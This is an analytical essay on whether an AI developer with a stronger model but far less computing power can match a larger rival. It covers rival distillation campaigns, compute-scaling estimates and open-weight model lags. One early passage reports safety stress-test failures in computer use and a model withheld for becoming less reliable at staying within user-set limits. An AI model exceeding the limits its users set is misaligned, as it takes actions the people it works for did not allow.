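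Review time can be a limit as well as money. If the developer in the first example gives half its chips to each model, it has 12,500 large copies and 125,000 small ones. Each large copy supervises ten small ones, so it can spend at most 2.4 hours reviewing a day's work from each. If it needs longer, unreviewed work piles up, and adding small copies makes it pile up faster. Something similar already happens at Anthropic, where agents spend most of their session time waiting for people.

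Developers can reduce the large model's reviewing load by using automatic tests to reject code that doesn't run, having small copies summarise their results, and having the large model check only a random sample or the results that would change the plan. Some mistakes will get through because the large model reads less. These methods are safest for work that a good verifier can check and weakest for work that requires judgement, where the reviewer has to look at the details. The large model may also overlook mistakes that its distilled students learned from it.

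Smaller models may need more supervision. Digital Trends reports that in OpenAI's stress tests of safety in computer use, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 4.3 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 2.4 percent. If a developer replaced each Astra copy with five Sol copies and the same rates applied, it would have about nine times as many failures. Stress tests are deliberately difficult, so failure rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. Larger models are not always safer, however. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it had become more capable but less reliable at staying within the limits that users set.

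### How rivals distil a model

Companies can also distil a model that belongs to someone else. If developer A sells access to its model, developer B can send the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. B usually sees only the text, so it can't train its student to match the full set of probabilities, as A can. But B can ask A's model to explain its reasoning step by step, which gives B's model worked examples to copy. B can also have A's model grade the answers from B's model, and use the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning.

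OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in 2025, after DeepSeek's inexpensive R1 model surprised the industry, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Just Security, an online journal on law and security, reports that OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In its letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that over the previous year Chinese companies had moved from simply copying written reasoning to multi-stage processes in which they generate data, clean it and then train their models to prefer better answers.

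In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed account published that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
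| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

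These numbers are small by the standards of AI training. If the average exchange had 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 8 trillion in the earlier training example. This is far too little to train a model from scratch, but it could teach specific skills to a model that has already learned from ordinary text. Even at GPT-6 Astra's price for written tokens, it would cost about $1.6 million.

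In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three companies that Anthropic had named, of distilling U.S. models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and claimed that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

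The agencies appear to be wrong in listing GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The accusers also have an interest in the matter, since Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. The Chinese government rejects the claims. The evidence of large-scale copying is fairly strong, because Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers, but nobody has published a test of how much worse the Chinese models would be without it.

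Distillation by rivals is difficult to stop. Anthropic uses programs that look for suspicious patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies also subtly change their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful, though they report that some distillers already check the quality of what they receive. A rival may not even need its own accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have been buying records of other people's conversations with American models. Those conversations come from legitimate accounts, so there may be nothing unusual for the model's developer to detect.

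## Whether a better model can make up for less computing power

When people do the research, a developer with few chips can still hire as many researchers as a rival with many chips. Once AI systems do the research, it no longer can, because the same chips run both the researchers and their experiments. For example, developer A might have a tenth of developer B's computing power. If each copy takes the same computing power to run and both developers divide their chips between copies and experiments in the same way, A has a tenth of B's copies and a tenth of its compute for experiments. A's copies have to be good enough to make up for both shortages.

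### The cost of a tenfold shortage

Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much having less computing power slows research while discussing export controls on chips. He guesses that cutting a developer's computing power to a fifth would slow improvements to its algorithms by a factor of about 2 if humans did the research, and about 3.5 if AI systems did all of it.

Suppose the pace of progress grows as computing power raised to some exponent. Greenblatt's second guess then gives

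exponent = ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.78

A tenfold shortage slows A down by a factor of 10^0.78, or about 6.

Greenblatt's figure of 3.5 combines the effects of having less compute for experiments and running fewer copies. He assumes that the pace of research grows as the square root of experiment compute and as the square root of the researchers' speed. Extra copies help less than extra speed, so he gives them an exponent of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The exponents for experiment compute and copies add up to 0.75, so a fivefold cut in compute slows research by a factor of 3.3. He rounds this up because he expects automated research to depend more on experiments than human research does, and because a developer short of chips may also have to run its copies more slowly. The survey numbers behind AI 2027 give exponents of 0.43 for experiments and 0.32 for copies, which also add up to 0.75.

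The factor of 6 is almost the same as the 6.25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland's eight friends gave for the difference between a company whose researchers were all as good as the best and one whose researchers were all median. On these figures, A could just keep up with B, a rival ten times its size, if A's copies matched the best human researcher and B's matched only the median one.

If each copy of A's model needs three times as much computing power, A has a thirtieth of B's copies. Giving experiments the 0.03 that Greenblatt added by rounding up, A's research is slower by

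30^0.25 × 10^0.53 ≈ 8

With copies of the best researcher, A would then move at about 80 percent of B's pace. This result depends heavily on the exponents. The first and last rows of the table only illustrate how low or high the exponents might be.

| Exponent for copies | Exponent for experiments | A's slowdown at equal cost per copy | A's slowdown at three times the cost per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
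| 0.15 | 0.40 | 3.5 times | 4.2 times |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 6 times | 8 times |
| 0.32 | 0.43 | 5.6 times | 8 times |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 10 times | 14 times |

A model that speeds up research 6.25 times wins easily in the first row and loses in the last.

By the same formula, with an exponent of 0.78, a model that doubles the pace makes up for having 2.4 times less computing power. AI Futures' forecasters now think the best researchers' taste is 4 to 4.35 times the median researcher's, up from 3.7. A gap of that size would make up for having about six times less computing power.

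### The lead that A needs

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research allows a rough estimate of how much more efficient A's algorithms would have to be than B's. He places the median employee of a leading AI company 1.5 standard deviations above the middle of the wider field, and its few best researchers 4.5 above. If each tenfold gain in effective compute adds 1.2 standard deviations, closing the gap of 3 standard deviations takes 2.5 tenfold gains, or about 300 times as much effective compute. A also trains its models with a tenth of B's computing power, so its algorithms would have to be about 3,000 times as efficient as B's.

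That is too pessimistic about A, because better algorithms also let each copy run on fewer chips. Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 standard deviations comes with three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. With a lead of 2.5 orders of magnitude, A could run 16 copies on the chips that B needs for one. Even with a tenth of B's chips, A would have more copies than B, and the shortage of chips would limit only its experiments.

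Counting all three gains, each tenfold lead in effective compute multiplies A's pace by about 3.1.

| Gain | Effect on the pace |
|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations of quality | 6.25^(1.2 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.1 times |
| 3 times the copies | 3^0.25 ≈ 1.3 times |
| 1.25 times the speed | 1.25^0.5 ≈ 1.1 times |
| All together | 3.1 times |

To offset a factor of 6, A needs a lead of about 1.6 orders of magnitude in effective compute. Effective compute has recently grown by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, so A's model would have to be about 16 months ahead of B's. Because A trains with less computing power, its algorithms would have to be about 400 times as efficient as B's (2.6 orders of magnitude).

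TasteVal suggests that A might need a shorter lead. If research taste keeps doubling every three months, a model eight months ahead would have six times the taste. But TasteVal's single-chip problems may be a poor guide to research on large clusters. Both estimates also multiply several guesses, so the lead A needs could be half or twice as long.

### Whether ability can replace chips

The calculation assumes that a better model speeds up research by the same factor no matter how few chips it has for experiments, which may be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats human labour, experiment compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks, and a shortage of any of them could reduce the value of the others.

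Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily research labour can replace chips. If both matter equally at the start, the usual formula is

research effort = (½ × chips^((σ − 1) ÷ σ) + ½ × labour^((σ − 1) ÷ σ))^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

Labour here includes the researchers' quality as well as their number. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of chips times the square root of labour. Greenblatt combines experiment compute with the researchers' speed in the same way. The table shows how much more research labour A would need to match B if A had a tenth of B's chips for experiments.

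| σ | Research labour A needs, compared with B |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | no amount is enough |

In the last case, A can never get beyond a fifth of B's research effort, even with perfect researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a company minimising its costs should increase its computing power per employee by σ percent. They estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests researchers can replace chips fairly easily.

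They then repeated the analysis with a different idea of what researchers need. As companies train larger models, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced computing power with

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x measures how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. If a run with a thousandth of the computing power predicts the result of a full one, x is 1,000. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that more labour adds nothing without more experiments.

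The data are too weak to decide between the two results. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) suggests that OpenAI used more computing power for research and experiments in 2024 than for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over the years would.

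Neither estimate includes differences in researchers' ability, which matter most for A. The evidence on compute bottlenecks seems mixed, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes it.

AI companies' behaviour gives some reason to doubt that they have reached a hard limit. They pay top researchers very large salaries, so better researchers must still add a lot with the chips available. Their researchers also keep asking for more chips, so more chips must still add a lot too. But these companies have plenty of both. A company with a tenth of the chips might be much closer to the point where better researchers have too few experiments to learn from.

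Under Whitfill and Wu's second formula, if A trains its largest model with a tenth of B's computing power, its experiments close to the size of that model also need a tenth as much. A can then run as many of these near-frontier experiments as B. Its shortage of chips would limit the size of its models but wouldn't slow its research into models of that size. However, A's methods might work less well in larger models, and B would find this out first.

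### Small experiments and large ones

A better researcher can add to a developer's labour or make each experiment more valuable, and which of these it does is crucial for A. When σ is 0.5, no amount of extra labour can make up for running only a tenth as many experiments as B. But if A's copies choose experiments that are each ten times as informative as B's, A gets as much out of its chips as B does. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that taste works this way, and the TasteVal results partly support this.

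Judgement can replace large experiments only if small ones contain enough information. Greenblatt argues that they often do. He points out that researchers first developed three important advances in language models with about as much computing power as one H100 chip provides in an hour, around ten million times less than today's largest training runs use. The three were the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), mixture of experts (which uses only part of a model for each token) and multi-query attention (which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text). They were the largest examples in a study that had claimed the most important advances required large amounts of computing power to develop.

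A small experiment can reveal an improvement even if it helps a small model only slightly. If a method saves 2 percent of the training compute in a tiny model, 4 percent in one ten times larger and 8 percent in one ten times larger again, a good researcher might guess that it will save far more in a very large model, while a less careful one might drop it after the first result. Better judgement would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's formula and so reduce the number of large runs that A needs.

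But these three advances may be unusually favourable examples. Large improvements are easier to spot than small ones, so researchers are more likely to find them early and in small models. Greenblatt thinks it quite plausible that the methods companies now keep secret are much harder to predict from small tests. If most improvements help larger models more, past progress in algorithms may also have depended on training runs constantly getting larger. A would then progress more slowly because it has fewer chances to find out what changes as models grow.

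The method that Wen and colleagues' AI researchers recently developed on small models had no clear effect when used to train Claude Sonnet 4. An experienced researcher might have predicted this, but nobody has tested whether more capable models are better at predicting which results will carry over to larger models.

### Jones's bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones gives a more pessimistic answer. In his model, research consists of many different tasks, and the ones that go badly hold back the rest. A parameter θ determines how strongly they do so. Jones often sets it to −1, which makes overall progress the harmonic average of progress on each task. This kind of average stays low if even one part is low. For example, the harmonic average of 1 and a million is less than 2.

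If a developer becomes m times as productive at tasks that take up a share s of its spending, its research speeds up by

gain = (1 − s + s ÷ √m)^(−2)

Jones uses this to show how little a very intelligent machine might achieve in some fields. If machines account for a third of spending on research and become infinitely productive, research goes only 2.25 times as fast. If AI can do only half of those machine tasks, because the rest need equipment such as microscopes, the gain falls to 1.44 times. The gain is much larger if machines also take over tasks that people still do. If infinitely capable machines took over 25 percent of those tasks, research could go four times as fast, and if they took over 90 percent, up to 225 times as fast.

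For A and B, AI already does all the thinking, and the remaining bottleneck is running experiments. In Jones's model, progress is proportional to the research budget, so A, with a tenth of B's resources, needs its better AI model to speed up research tenfold to match B. The table applies the formula to a developer that divides its spending between thinking and experiments.

| Share of spending on thinking | Gain if thinking becomes 10 times as productive | Gain if it improves without limit |
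|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.7 times | 2.25 times |
| Half | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 70 percent | 3.7 times | 11 times |
| 90 percent | 6.8 times | 100 times |

Even with a perfect model, A could catch up only if thinking made up more than 68 percent of its spending. Nobody knows what that share will be once AI systems do all the research, but it is probably lower in work that requires large training runs than in writing software.

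Jones expects superintelligent AI to have much larger effects in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research lies somewhere between these and fields such as drug development, where experiments take up much more of the work. The value of −1 for θ comes mainly from a study of scientists and inventors that estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields. A value of −1 was typical of those fields, but the study compared people, not AI systems, and θ could be different for AI research.

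A more important reply is that the table treats experiments as a separate task that better judgement can't make more productive. If it can, the tasks that improve make up a larger share of spending, and the limit on A's progress rises or disappears.

Jones has a good argument against expecting too much from a better model. A computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists don't understand the economy millions of times better as a result. Enormous gains in one task have often had modest effects on a whole field. The comparison probably exaggerates the limit, because a better AI researcher would improve the choice of experiments as well as the calculations, while a computer that inverts matrices doesn't choose what to study. It is still a strong reason to doubt that A's advantage would keep growing in proportion to its model's ability.

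### Whether the lead grows

A's lead can also grow or shrink over time, because faster research produces better models, which speed up research further. If each order of magnitude of lead multiplies A's pace by 3.1, then with a lead of two orders of magnitude A would progress about 1.6 times as fast as B, and its lead would widen. With a lead of only one, A would progress about half as fast as B, and B would catch up. The tipping point lies between these two leads, and a developer slightly below it could lose its whole advantage despite starting with the better model.

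Real leads are unlikely to be so simple, because the leader has already found the easier improvements and the next ones are harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* discusses this for the field as a whole, using a ratio called r. If r is above 1, progress adds research labour faster than new ideas become harder to find, and research accelerates. The paper cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but describes the estimates as relying on limited data. If the estimates are right, a lead of a few months would become more valuable, because each month would contain more progress.

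A also needs time to turn better algorithms into a better model. A large training run that takes B one month would take A ten months. A would have to train smaller models or update them less often. AI Futures recently added retraining time to its model of automated research and found somewhat slower acceleration.

B can also distil A's model or copy what A discovers. Researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their methods, and knowing that something is possible makes it easier to find. If B learns every new method after a fixed delay, A's algorithms can never be ahead by more than what A discovers during that delay.

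A needs its algorithms to be 2.6 orders of magnitude ahead of B's. At the recent rate of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, it would have to keep its discoveries secret for more than two years. The actual time would be longer, because that rate also includes growth in training compute. About five months of secrecy would be enough if progress reached six orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation, as Greenblatt guesses. Faster research makes A's advantage easier to protect, provided that it doesn't also help B work out A's methods.

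If all of A's methods leak, B can use them in a training run ten times as large. Greenblatt estimates that B's model would then be about 1.2 standard deviations better than A's, and that B could run three times as many copies on each chip. A would have lost both of its advantages. B might delay the training run if it needed its chips for customers, but it would have a strong reason to start.

A can also use its better model to earn money and buy more chips. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 they grew at a rate of 80-fold a year, which left the company severely short of chips. It then signed a deal for the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Chips that are serving customers can't do research at the same time,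 so a successful product can slow down research before it pays for more computing power.

### Chinese developers and the four-month lag

US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. This compares only one site in each country, so it doesn't measure either country's total computing power.

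Despite the shortage, Chinese developers have stayed fairly close. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The average gap was 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American models are open, so the gap is only an approximate measure of China's position.

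The same data include rough estimates of the computing power used for training.

| Model | Release | Training compute, in trillion trillion operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scored within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the training compute. Grok 4 used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. These differences in compute are large enough to suggest that methods can matter more than the size of a training run, although Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap.

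The lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for understanding photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily, and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. AI Futures also doubts the four-month figure, because it would imply that a Chinese developer had already matched Claude Mythos Preview. However, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

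Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, cites ECI data in which the gap has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It warns that the index tests models in simple set-ups, without the software they normally use for coding. But a steady gap is hard to explain if each developer depends only on its own research. By Greenblatt's guess for human-run research, a company with a tenth of the computing power would progress about 2.7 times more slowly and fall more than seven months further behind in a year.

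Chinese developers may be less short of computing power than this assumes, or computing power may matter less. The more likely explanation is that followers learn from leaders through published research, distillation and products they can study. These companies are poor examples of A because they are behind as well as short of chips. Their progress is still good evidence that advances in algorithms spread to competitors within months, at least while people do most of the research.

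### Who uses the largest clusters

Ownership of large data centres is a misleading guide to which developers have the most computing power, because the owner and the user can be different companies. Colossus 1 was the world's largest AI data centre from September 2024 until June 2025, according to Epoch AI. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, owns its chips, but Anthropic has been using the site since the two companies made a deal in May 2026 (Epoch AI, *Colossus 1*, 2026). SpaceXAI still trains its models at Colossus 2.

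The ranking also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. Colossus 2 is still the largest by computing capacity, because the Amazon chips at New Carlisle do fewer calculations per watt than Nvidia's newest ones.

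Epoch AI's estimates of the total computing power each developer uses are more helpful. The table compares them with the ECI score of one leading model from each developer. The models date from early 2026, except Grok 4, which is from July 2025.

| Developer | Chips used at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | 90 percent interval | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | GPT-5.5 | 158.2 |
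| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Grok 4 | 147.4 |

The companies rank in the same order by chips and by scores, so in this small sample better models and more computing power always go together. The match is weaker than it looks, because the differences between the first four models are smaller than the margins of error and Grok 4 is too old for a fair comparison. The table also leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not make generally available. Including it might have moved Anthropic up the ranking.

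SpaceXAI used the least computing power of the five developers, although people often cite it as an example of a developer with huge clusters and weaker models. It had the largest single site for a time, while OpenAI and Google spread their computing power over many sites. Meta fits that description slightly better, since its Prometheus data centre has also been the largest single site and it had almost as many chips as Anthropic, but its model, Muse Spark, was only about a point behind Anthropic's.

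Anthropic is the closest real example of a lab with a better model but less computing power. At the end of 2025 it had about two thirds as much computing power as OpenAI. But Claude Fable 5.1 tied with GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in September 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score for research taste on TasteVal.

The size of Anthropic's disadvantage is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its estimate mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI at 1.9. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look smaller, but reported spending suggests an even larger gap. Anthropic paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, while OpenAI paid $16.3 billion. The spending gap may be larger because Anthropic's chips were cheaper or because many of them arrived late in the year.

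At an exponent of 0.78, Anthropic's research would have to be about 1.3 times as productive as OpenAI's to make up for the difference in chips, and about 2 times as productive to make up for the difference in spending. The gap in computing power for research may also have been smaller than the gap in total computing power, because OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, while most of Anthropic's spending on computing went to research and training. If Anthropic used 60 percent of its chips for research, OpenAI would have had only about 1.2 times as many chips for research.

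A developer can compete for the lead with somewhat less computing power, but there is no recent example of one doing so with a tenth as much. Such a case may never last long, because a better model attracts customers and investors who pay for more chips. A developer in B's position whose models are less popular may profit most from its extra chips by renting them to A. SpaceX now rents some of its computing power to Anthropic and Google.
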